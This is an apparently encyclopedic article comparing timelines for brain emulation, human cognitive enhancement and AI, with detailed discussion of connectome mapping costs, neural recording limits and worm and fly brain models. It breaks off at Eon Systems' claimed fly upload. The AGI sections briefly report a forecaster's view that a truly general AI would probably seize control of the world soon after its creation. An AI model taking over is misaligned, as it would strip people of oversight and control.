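# Timelines for Brain Emulation and Human Cognitive Enhancement Compared with AI Progress

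## Brain emulation, human enhancement and AI, and why their order matters

Whole-brain emulation, human cognitive enhancement and artificial intelligence (AI) are three ways minds more capable than today's people could come to exist. Emulation means reproducing the workings of a brain in software. Cognitive enhancement means raising a person's mental abilities above what they would otherwise be. AI systems borrow a few ideas from the brain, such as networks of simple connected units, but their designers do not copy any actual brain. Writers on the future of AI have treated the three together since at least the early 1990s, largely because of the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue aims that people would endorse even when it is more capable than they are. Enhanced people, or emulations of able people, might solve that problem or supervise the AI systems, but only if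 they exist in time.

### What an emulation copies

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Neurons usually pass signals at synapses, junctions where a spike releases chemicals that make the receiving cell more or less likely to fire, depending on the type of synapse. A single neuron may have thousands of these connections, and roughly speaking it fires when enough excitation reaches it at once. The brain processes information as patterns of spikes, and the wiring and the strength of each synapse determine which patterns spread. It stores information in the same network, where activity strengthens some synapses and weakens others, new connections grow and old ones disappear. Neuroscientists call these changes plasticity and take a memory to be a lasting change of this kind. Hormones and other chemicals also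 shift the behaviour of large groups of neurons together. Schons argues in *Building Brains on a Computer* that any workable emulation must include the wiring, the activity, the plasticity and at least some of this chemical background.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes brain simulations from brain emulations. A simulation is a computer model that matches the brain's outputs without necessarily reproducing the processes that led to them. An emulation produces those outputs through the same internal chain of cause and effect, at some chosen level of biological detail.

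Their example is a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent a plausible answer, because the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it was not there.

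The distinction comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, who also give it a mathematical form. Suppose a system has a state x, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule f under inputs I, and which yields outputs O through a function g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the original if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a set tolerance. It emulates the original if F is also the same as the original's rule f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A model of a brain would probably fail this strict test. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial error can grow until the model no longer matches the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the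 model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own random noise, so that the model does something the brain might have done.

A faithful model may need only neurons and synapses, or it may need individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues leave that question to experiment, but propose a "minimal brain emulation", a set of requirements for wiring, cell types, plasticity, chemical signalling and timing that a model must meet to count as an emulation. They reserve "whole brain" for models that include at least 90% of the neurons. Because they measure accuracy separately, a model could meet the minimum requirements and still be a poor predictor of the brain it represents.

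A brain emulation also need not reproduce a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom use "mind emulation" for a brain model detailed and correct enough to produce the effects of a mind, and "person emulation" for one that reproduces a specific individual's mind, popularly called mind uploading or mind transfer. A generic emulation might have typical human wiring and the ability to learn, but no specific person's memories. An upload has to preserve the particular synaptic changes that hold one person's memories and character, which demands a lot of the scanning. The difference matters for safety because a plan that relies on copying a few people known to have good judgement needs uploads. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, predicted that imperfect emulation would yield "a distorted human-ish mind" before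 anyone could copy a person with beliefs and personality intact.

### Forms of enhancement

Germline methods choose or change the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the effect is present from birth. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who researches and advocates this route, calls it reprogenetics. Biological methods for adults include drugs, editing the genes of brain cells and transplanting stem cells into the brain. Implants, or brain-computer interfaces, use electrodes to pass signals between neurons and a machine.

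Software tools extend what a person can do without changing the brain. They count as enhancement on a broad definition, which the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge adopted early. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He wanted human-computer teams in chess tournaments and better software for group work, and called this approach intelligence amplification. Benson-Tilsen uses nearly the same phrase, human intelligence amplification, but focuses on the "strong" kind, which would raise people to today's highest levels of ability or beyond.

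### What people mean by AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do, but definitions vary widely. In *My AI Opinions*, the essayist Scott Alexander has in mind AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He thinks current models are in one sense already smart enough, since they can answer questions in quantum physics, but they still get confused, show little initiative, misjudge their situation and make things up. He sees these faults diminishing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a narrower milestone called the Automated Coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AI could reach either threshold with some further progress in its present direction.

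In his *FAQ* of August 2026 on whether AGI will come too soon for reprogenetics to matter, Benson-Tilsen instead reserves "actual" AGI for a system that has its own fluid intelligence and software's advantages in improving itself. He thinks such a system would probably take over the world soon after its creation. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the capacity to work out new things, from crystallised intelligence, the skill and knowledge a mind has already built up. Benson-Tilsen argues that current models got most of their abilities by absorbing crystallised intelligence that humans had produced. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, he says that a child forms the concept of a chair largely unaided and attaches the word to it afterwards, and he denies that language models gain concepts in that way.

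Demski agreed that the models of the time had many of the weaknesses Benson-Tilsen listed, including their need for large amounts of data and their trouble with unfamiliar problems, but he doubted that these weaknesses were fundamental. A model that only imitates text can become only about as capable as the people who wrote it, but developers had since added training on human judgements of quality, and later training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Developers can also fail and try again as often as they like. He also thought AI need not match people at everything, because a system good enough at AI research could help remove its own remaining limitations.

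The choice of definition affects every comparison of dates. Two forecasters can agree about what AI does now and how fast it is improving, and still name years far apart, because one means AI that can do office work and the other means AI that could seize power. The difference matters a lot for the slower human routes, because there is still time for enhanced humans to grow up or for emulation to mature if people remain in control of very capable AI, but not if AI takes over.

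### The question of order

In an essay for a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge had already discussed whether enhancement or emulation can arrive before AI that people cannot control, and whether working on them would bring that AI closer. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, intimate links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He thought intelligence amplification was a much easier route than pure AI because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He had also hoped to show that it was clearly safer, but admitted that he could not. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite. Vinge added that people's evolutionary inheritance makes them treat competition as deadly, so a mind built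 from nothing might be kinder than an amplified human one. He did not expect laws to delay progress, since whoever obeyed a ban would lose the lead to someone else. If he was right about that, which route comes first depends only on how fast each one advances relative to the others.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap set out an engineering plan for brain emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues still use its definitions and measure the field's progress from its date. The roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop of specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology, held at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in May 2007. It proposed scanning a brain in fine detail, turning the scan into a software model and running the model on a sufficiently powerful computer. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesized that a complete database of the brain's parts, together with the local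 rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, would be enough to emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence.

This led Sandberg and Bostrom to a comparison with AI that seems odd now. Emulation seemed to have a well-defined goal that engineers might reach by extending existing technology, whereas there was no clear way to measure how far AI still had to go. That is a reason to think emulation is easier to plan, but not a reason to expect it sooner, and they did not present it as one. The workshop also excluded social and ethical consequences, so the roadmap did not address what an early emulation would be useful for.

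Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", according to the study guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. It names five routes to it: AI, emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. In an article for The Conversation the same year, Bostrom wrote that enhancing human beings first was perhaps the most attractive path. He thought smarter people would make faster progress in computer science and so bring machine superintelligence sooner. He did not think enhancement would let people keep pace with machines, whose ultimate limits lie far beyond those of any biological brain. On balance he still preferred it, because more competent people would be in charge when the change came. His argument holds only if the benefit of their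 better judgement outweighs the harm of having less time.

Bostrom thought the case for emulation was more doubtful. He expected that, long before it succeeded, emulation research would probably spill over into "neuromorphic" AI, systems that use principles taken from the brain without reproducing one. *Superintelligence 27*, a later instalment of the study guide, summarises the book's argument that even a world with emulations would still face a second transition, to AI proper. Emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but it is unclear whether it lowers the total risk. Promoting it makes more sense for someone who expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time.

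More recent writers still hope that much smarter people could solve alignment if AGI were somehow delayed, but they worry more about timing. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen credits this hope chiefly to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI. He also considers the objection that some of those people would build AGI instead, and replies that greater intelligence would help alignment more than it would help AGI development. AI builders can learn from repeated failures, while alignment may allow only one attempt and so depends more on theory and foresight. That is a fair point about alignment, but it fits poorly with his other view, that AGI itself still requires ideas nobody has had. If so, brilliant people could supply those ideas too, and whether they helped alignment more would depend on what they chose to work on.

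The simpler problem is that these technologies may arrive too late. Children with improved genes need at least 15 or 20 years before they can contribute, and Benson-Tilsen concedes in the *FAQ* that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. Enhancing adults would avoid this wait, but someone would first have to invent methods that work. Schons, an emulation researcher, entered the field mainly to reduce the dangers of advanced AI by transferring human ways of thinking into AI models. He has since become less sure of that motive because AI is developing so quickly.

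Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes how AI models that year were already completing software engineering tasks that would take a human professional a full day, and were improving faster than testers could measure. In August 2026, Benson-Tilsen still thought that AGI, by his more demanding definition, probably did not exist.

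## Cost and speed trends in mapping and recording brains

Emulating a brain requires a map of all its neurons and the synapses between them, called a connectome, and recordings of its living activity. Mapping has become far cheaper since the first connectome appeared in 1986, and the remaining work mostly requires machines and labour. Recording has improved more slowly, and physical limits constrain it in brains the size of a mouse's or larger.

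### From tissue to map

Mapping starts with a dead brain. Technicians pump chemicals through the tissue to preserve its structure, cut it into blocks, then either slice the blocks very thinly or swell them in a gel. They photograph the result under a microscope, and software traces each neuron from image to image. People then correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading.

The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide. To follow them, mappers need images in which each point covers only 10 to 20 nanometres. An ordinary light microscope can't distinguish points closer together than about 250 nanometres, so for decades mappers depended on electron microscopes. The fastest of these scan with 91 beams at once. They can capture 3.6 billion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second in bursts, but Zanichelli and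 colleagues put the sustained rate at 100 to 200 million, after accounting for downtime and sample changes.

*Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* (Jain, 2024) describes the mapping of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which a surgeon had removed from a patient with epilepsy. A team at Harvard cut the sample into more than 5,000 slices and spent 326 days imaging them, which produced 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes) of data. The sample contained about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses. Proofreaders have fully checked only about 100 of those neurons, and a whole human brain is 1.2 million times larger than the sample.

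Tracing software can mistakenly break one neuron into pieces or join two neurons into one. An axon one millimetre long can cross 50,000 images, so even a low error rate per image is likely to spoil its tracing. Schons reports that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron but 40 hours or more for a large mouse neuron with many branches.

Most of the cost of mapping a mouse brain is the labour of proofreading. *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from the British medical research charity Wellcome, proposed mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse within 10 to 15 years and named proofreading as the most expensive step. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) breaks the estimated cost into $300 million for imaging, $800 million for aligning the images and tracing neurons, and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading.

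Wellcome estimates in its report that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) cites the same report for a much higher figure, 300,000 to 1 million. The higher range fits the budget if proofreaders earn about $10 an hour. For comparison, volunteers and experts spent 33 person-years proofreading the brain of an adult fly.

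### Cheaper images and fewer corrections

Expansion microscopy lowers the cost of imaging. Researchers embed tissue in a gel that swells in water, and the tissue stretches with it. At 16-fold expansion, a detail 20 nanometres across grows to 320 nanometres, which a light microscope can resolve.

*Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called LICONN that uses this approach. With a standard light microscope, the team imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, sharply enough to trace all the neurons in it. They traced the neurons with the same kind of software used for electron microscopy and corrected the output by hand, reaching similar accuracy. LICONN therefore avoids the cost of an electron microscope, which can reach $10 million, but still requires proofreading.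 Stains can also mark particular proteins, which reveal whether a synapse excites or inhibits and where two neurons share a direct electrical connection. Electron images mostly lack these details.

E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, wants to make proofreading largely unnecessary. In its PRISM method, viruses carry genes for 18 marker proteins into neurons, and each neuron makes a random subset of them. The 2^18 (262,144) possible combinations serve as barcodes. If damage or blur interrupts an axon, software can look for the same barcode on the other side of the gap. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in the mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than single-colour labels did.

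Delivery is the weak point. The viruses would have to reach nearly every neuron, but one of the better ones that doctors could inject into the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of brain cells. Living neurons have to make the proteins, so a human donor would need the treatment before death.

Google's PATHFINDER works on electron microscope images and needs no genetic treatment. It generates many possible ways of joining the traced fragments. A neural network trained on thousands of human-checked neurons then scores how closely each resulting shape resembles a real cell, and the system rejects implausible joins. Its developers reported that, on high-quality images, proofreaders could get through 84 times as much tissue as before.

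Schons gives the new pace as 67,200 cubic microns an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain of roughly 500 cubic millimetres would still take about 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years, and cost $74 million at $10 an hour. A later Google result points to a similar total. 4o4 AI's *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* reports that adding artificial neuron shapes to PATHFINDER's training data cut its errors by 4.4%, which Google equated to 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain. If labour falls in proportion to errors, the whole job would take about 3,600 person-years.

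Other groups have made smaller gains. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on corrections people had made to a fruit fly map, and calculated that the model could deliver 90% of the value of one proofreading procedure for a fifth of the cost. The model also automatically attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken one person four years, but this raised the share of connections captured by only 1.3 percentage points. *Probe-EM* (2026) describes a tracing tool that reduces manual proofreading time by a third. People still do the final checks in all of these systems.

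### The $100 million mouse

Schons argues that expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER could together make a full mouse connectome possible in about five years for $100 million, a hundredth of the Wellcome estimate. Payne, who works at E11 Bio, made a similar prediction in December 2024. He expects light microscopes to cut imaging costs tenfold, more efficient software to cut tracing costs 10- to 100-fold, and barcodes to remove most of the proofreading. Those savings would reduce the imaging cost in the Wellcome budget to about $30 million and the tracing cost to between $8 million and $80 million.

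The arithmetic works only if every saving holds at full scale and all of them can be combined. Electron microscopes with PATHFINDER would be a more conservative choice, because both already exist. Imaging would then cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading about $74 million, not counting tracing. Later in the same essay, Schons estimates that a first mouse map would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones in the tens of millions. The evidence so far supports his estimate for the first map better than it supports $100 million.

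E11 Bio is far from its goal of imaging a whole mouse brain by the end of 2029, which it planned to reach by increasing the volume it images about tenfold each year. Its hippocampus trial covered 0.01 cubic millimetres and traced only a sparse set of the neurons in it. In July 2026, E11 Bio's *Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience* still featured that volume. A mouse brain is 50,000 times larger, so imaging a whole one would take nearly five more years of tenfold annual growth.

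The MICrONS consortium produced the largest dense map of mouse brain tissue to date, covering one cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The New York Times (2025) reported that the team cut the tissue into 28,000 slices and charted 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. By January 2025, proofreaders had corrected the reconstructions of about 1,700 axons.

The next goal is 10 cubic millimetres, about 2% of the brain. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched a $150 million programme in 2023 that includes two projects of this size, one at Harvard and one at the Allen Institute in Seattle. NIH's grant record for the Allen Institute project, *BRAIN CONNECTS*, and its counterpart for Harvard both give an end date of August 2028. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that changes in NIH priorities seemed to have hit the Harvard project in early 2025, though its technical work was continuing.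 The programme continues, and NIH's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)* invites new proposals, with deadlines in July 2026 and February 2027. In Britain, a 2024 Wellcome grant, *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*, supports work meant to lead from small vertebrates to the mouse.

The largest complete map in late 2026 was of a male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced its publication in September in *A connectomics milestone*, after a ten-year collaboration between Google and the Janelia Research Campus. The map covers 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. According to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, it is the first connectome of a full central nervous system with the brain and nerve cord intact, so researchers can follow a circuit from the eyes to the legs. Checking and labelling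 a fly's neurons still takes years of human effort. Schons had expected the connectome of a larval zebrafish in 2026, but in September Januszewski and Jain still described the fully proofread version as upcoming. For the mouse, they mentioned only a map of part of the brain.

### Extrapolating the cost per neuron

The first worm connectome cost about $5 million, adjusted for inflation, or $16,500 for each of the worm's 302 neurons. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. In rodents, Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate $400 in direct wages, or $500 to $1,000 through a commercial service. These prices are for pyramidal cells, which are among the hardest neurons to trace, so multiplying them by the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would overstate the cost of proofreading it. To map a complete brain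 for about $1 billion, the total cost per neuron would have to be roughly $10 for a mouse and $0.01 for a human.

Between 1986 and 2024 the cost fell from $16,500 to $100, halving about every 5.2 years. At that pace, it would take about another 69 years to reach $0.01, in the early 2090s.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the findings by Zanichelli, Schons and their co-authors, projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. The cost would have fallen a hundredfold in six years, halving every 11 months.

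| Assumption | Starting cost | Years to $10 (mouse) | Years to $0.01 (human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run pace, from small-animal cost | $100 | 17 | 69 |
| Long-run pace, from rodent proofreading cost | $1,000 | 34 | 86 |
| One 84-fold cut in rodent proofreading, then long-run pace | $12 | 1 | 53 |
| Pace needed for $1 by 2030, continued | $100 | 3 | 12 |

Much depends on whether PATHFINDER is a one-off improvement or the start of a faster trend. With a single 84-fold cut, the mouse target is almost within reach, but the human target is still half a century away.

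None of these rows is a forecast. The long-run pace is based on two end points from different species, and the fast pace extends a projection six years past its end. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that nobody can yet draw a precise historical trend for tracing methods, because published tests differ in computing power, image quality and the neurons they target.

Better proofreading alone also cannot bring the cost down to the human target of a cent per neuron. Wellcome's imaging budget works out at $3 to $4 per mouse neuron, which is within a $10 target but hundreds of times more than a cent, and a human neuron takes up about twice as much tissue.

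### Microscope-years for a human brain

Scanning work can be measured in microscope-years, each being the work one microscope does in a year of continuous running. At 10-nanometre resolution, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10^17 voxels. An electron microscope that captures 200 million voxels a second would need 2.5 billion seconds to image them all. That is about 80 microscope-years, or four years for 20 microscopes. This figure is a projection from the speed of the machines. Nobody has carried out the scan, although people sometimes quote the figure as the time one took.

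The projection may be optimistic as well. The Allen Institute plans to image up to 10 cubic millimetres over five years with two 91-beam microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 such microscopes, or 200 to 250 microscope-years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so it would need around 190,000 microscope-years on the first estimate and 480,000 to 600,000 on the second. Mineault and colleagues give a similar total of 50,000 microscopes working for a decade.

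LICONN, an expansion microscopy method, imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope running continuously would cover 1.35 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take about 900,000 microscope-years. LICONN used a standard microscope that captured about 17 million voxels a second. A newer design, ExA-SPIM, captures 946 million, 56 times as many, and has imaged entire mouse brains in a day per colour. At that speed, a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years. But ExA-SPIM has so far worked at a resolution much too coarse for tracing every neuron, and the lower estimate assumes that a microscope can match that speed while imaging tissue expanded as much as LICONN's.

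An ExA-SPIM microscope costs $175,000 to $250,000. Scanning a human brain in one year would require 16,000 of them, at a total cost of $2.8 billion to $4 billion. The lowest estimates for a first human brain come from this figure, which covers only the microscopes. A five-year scan would need 3,200 microscopes, costing less than $1 billion.

Schons estimates the cost of a first human map at about $100 billion. He takes the cost of a first mouse map, in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and multiplies it by 1,000. His figure covers the whole project at current equipment prices and assumes that software does nearly all the proofreading. Later human maps would cost tens of billions, because the microscopes would already be there. Multiplying by 1,000 is optimistic, since a human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain.

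Electron microscopy could also cost $100 billion, but only with cheap microscopes. If each one lasts five years, 190,000 microscope-years of imaging would require 38,000 microscopes. To keep the total at $100 billion, each would have to cost about $1.3 million, plus the same amount for maintenance. Actual microscope prices range from $0.5 million to $10 million. Scaling up Wellcome's imaging budget by volume gives $480 billion to $720 billion. Mineault and colleagues estimate $20 trillion to $59 trillion when older proofreading methods are included.

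Storage adds to these costs. An uncompressed scan of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with about 16 zettabytes for all the world's digital storage in 2025. The best compression methods shrink such images up to 128-fold without harming neuron tracing, which would reduce the scan to about 20 exabytes, still more than a large commercial data centre typically holds.

### Recording a living brain

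A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each one responds to its inputs or how fast it recovers after firing. Modellers set these values by adjusting a model until it matches recordings from a living brain. They also need recordings to test the model.

Electrodes can time individual spikes to the millisecond, but they record at most a few thousand neurons at once and damage the tissue they pass through. Calcium imaging covers many more neurons. Researchers genetically alter the cells to glow when active and film them through a microscope. The record in a mouse is about one million neurons near the surface of the cortex, just over 1% of the brain's total, at two frames a second. That is too slow to separate the spikes of a neuron that is firing rapidly. Voltage imaging is fast enough, at 400 frames a second, but in mice it has recorded only about 300 neurons at a time.

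Schons sets the goal at 200 samples a second from every neuron, which comes to 14 billion samples a second for a mouse and 17 trillion for a human. Recording one million neurons at two frames a second yields 2 million samples a second, a shortfall of about 7,000-fold for a mouse and nearly 9-million-fold for a human. Recording capacity has grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. At that pace, reaching the goal would take 55 years for a mouse and about a century for a human.

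Even this assumes the trend can continue, and there is good reason to doubt it. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Faster cameras don't help with deeper neurons. Mapping avoids this problem because the tissue is dead, so technicians can cut it up and take as long as they need. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that no current or easily foreseeable technology will record all of a mouse's neurons at useful speeds.

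Small animals' brains are also difficult to record. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any species at once. The best attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half the neurons of an immobilised worm. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice its own width every second, so tracking software loses the cells.

For mammals, researchers have proposed inferring brain activity from structure. They would record neural activity in small animals and then map the same animals' brains, to learn how a neuron's shape, connections and proteins predict its activity. They would then apply those rules to larger brains that they can map but not record. A few datasets combine recordings and maps from the same animal. MICrONS recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse over nearly 20 hours before slicing the tissue. A zebrafish project that has cost more than $10 million since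 2019 recorded 70,000 neurons in one larva and then scanned its brain, and Google has released a preliminary version of the combined data.

Some evidence suggests that this can work for a single circuit. Januszewski and Jain describe a 2026 study led by Columbia University, which combined the wiring of part of an elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other information to model in detail how that circuit learns. Nobody has done the same for a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved problem, and Schons calls it speculative and "surprisingly underexplored".

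The inference also affects the cost of the map because it probably requires knowing which proteins each synapse contains. Nobody knows how many of these proteins matter. Current methods can label about 20 in one sample, over several rounds of staining and imaging, but Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds. The tissue has to be imaged again in each round, so four rounds would increase the imaging time from 16,000 microscope-years to 64,000.

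## What computer models of whole animal brains can and cannot do

A connectome is a static map of an animal's neural wiring. To find out how much of the animal's behaviour the wiring explains, researchers turn the map into a running model, give it artificial sensory input and compare its responses with the real animal's. The best models so far can predict which neurons take part in a simple reflex such as feeding, but none of them can learn. The most publicised model, a virtual fruit fly that appeared in March 2026, got much of its lifelike movement from software unrelated to the connectome.

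### Worm models

The roundworm *C. elegans* was the first animal to have its connectome mapped, yet nobody has emulated it. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, models the worm down to its ion channels, the pores that carry electric current into and out of a cell. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model can produce basic crawling, but signals run only from the nervous system to the body, so nothing the body touches affects the neurons. Its builders had recordings for only a few of the ion channels and had to infer the rest from similar channels in other species.

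BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's team at Peking University published in December 2024, adds feedback from the environment to the neurons. *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* describes the model, which includes 136 neurons involved in sensing and movement. The team built each neuron from data on its shape, ion channels and electrical behaviour, and connected the neurons according to the connectome. The resulting network had the right structure but unrealistic activity, so the team adjusted the strength of each connection, and whether it excited or inhibited, until the activity was realistic. The simulated worm crawls in a natural-looking zigzag and combines simple sensory signals.

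The 136-neuron model is a real advance on OpenWorm, but it includes less than half of the worm's 302 neurons, too few for a "whole brain" model by the standard of Zanichelli and colleagues. Fitting the model's connections also makes its crawling harder to interpret. If modellers can choose the strength and sign of every connection, a model that crawls well shows only that some combination of those values can produce crawling, and the worm itself may use a different one.

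Experiments on living worms suggest that wiring alone would not have been enough. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Randi and others, who stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and measured how signals spread across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes the connectome did not predict, because worm neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with.

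### A fly brain that predicts reflexes

Wiring explains more in the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's brain with one simple rule, called leaky integrate-and-fire. Each neuron has a voltage v, which incoming spikes push up or down and which otherwise leaks back to its resting level. When v reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets:

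dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T,  dg/dt = −g / τ

Here g is the total input from the synapses. Whenever a connected neuron fires, g rises or falls by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two cells, depending on whether the sending neuron is excitatory or inhibitory. The resting voltage is −52 millivolts, the threshold is −45, and the time constants T and τ are 20 and 5 milliseconds. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses must deliver a spike at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire. The team could tune only the 0.275 figure. The other electrical values came from earlier work on flies, and the synapse counts came from the connectome. The team classified neurons as excitatory or inhibitory using software that predicts each neuron's chemical transmitter from electron microscope images.

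The first tests concerned feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, or mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second, MN9 fired in every run. The team then randomly shuffled the strengths of the model's connections and repeated the test 100 times, and MN9 responded robustly only once. The response therefore depended on the fly's actual wiring.

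The team also tested predictions that nobody could have built into the model. One group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, was thought to attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, though not strongly enough to stop a fly from responding to very sweet food. When the team used light to activate the neurons in living flies, the flies stopped extending the proboscis to weak sugar water but still extended it to strong sugar water, as the model had predicted.

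Grooming uses a separate circuit, in which touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae cause the fly to wipe them with its front legs. The model identified the cell types that earlier experiments had shown to be important. It also predicted that one group of touch neurons, with 103 synapses onto a key cell in the circuit, would strongly activate that cell, while another group, with 78, would not. Recordings from real flies confirmed this.

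Of the 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% agreed with experiment. However, 106 of them came from a single screen in which the team activated one cell type at a time and watched for proboscis movement. Only 14 of the 106 cell types caused any movement, so predicting "no movement" every time would have scored 87%. The model scored 95%. It predicted movement for 11 cell types and was right about 10, and it predicted no movement for the other 95 and was wrong about four. The ten correct positives are still impressive because so few cell types caused movement. Without the screen, the model's accuracy was 84%.

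Many real neurons fire all the time, and silencing one can release others from inhibition. The model cannot reproduce this because all its neurons are silent until something stimulates them. It also failed on a cell type that seems to signal with neuropeptides, which are slow chemical messengers. Shiu and colleagues expect poor results wherever constant inhibition or neuropeptides matter a lot. The model also leaves out hunger, memory and direct electrical junctions between cells. Its results show that wiring carries a great deal of information about short reflexes, but they don't show that wiring alone is enough to emulate a fly.

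### Predicting a fish and filling a supercomputer

Research on larval zebrafish starts from recordings of neural activity, because the fish is transparent and a microscope can film most of its brain. ZAPBench, which Google and its academic partners released in 2025, uses data from the project that recorded a larva's neurons as it responded to moving patterns and other visual displays, and then scanned its brain. Competing models receive a stretch of the recording and must predict each neuron's activity for about the next 30 seconds. The first entries included general forecasting methods and networks that work directly on the video. They did better than simple guesses, such as each neuron's average activity, but left a lot of room for improvement.

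A model could score well on ZAPBench without being an emulation. Networks trained on recordings from 284 worms can already predict worm activity about 20 seconds ahead from statistical patterns alone. ZAPBench could become a stronger test once the map of the fish's brain is finished, because researchers will then be able to check whether a model that includes the true wiring predicts better than one without it.

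The largest demonstration had the least biological detail. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a network of 86 billion simplified spiking neurons, as many as in a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics processors. Each second of brain time took about two minutes to simulate. Nobody has a human connectome, so the team estimated the wiring from a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan, which shows bundles of fibres between regions but no individual synapses. The smallest detail in an ordinary brain scan is about a cubic millimetre, which holds thousands of neurons, so the team filled in the connections within each such block statistically.

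The Fudan team adjusted the network until its overall activity resembled signals from a brain scanner, which track blood flow and average over very large numbers of neurons. Many different networks could match such a signal. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* made this complaint about an earlier generation of projects: "Anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim it's like a brain." The Fudan run is good evidence that computers can simulate a network as large as a human brain, but it gives almost no evidence about whether anyone could make that network think.

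### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

Philip Shiu is head of engineering at Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that aims to emulate human brains. In early March 2026 the company released a video in which a virtual fly walks across a sandy arena towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae and begins to eat. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy".

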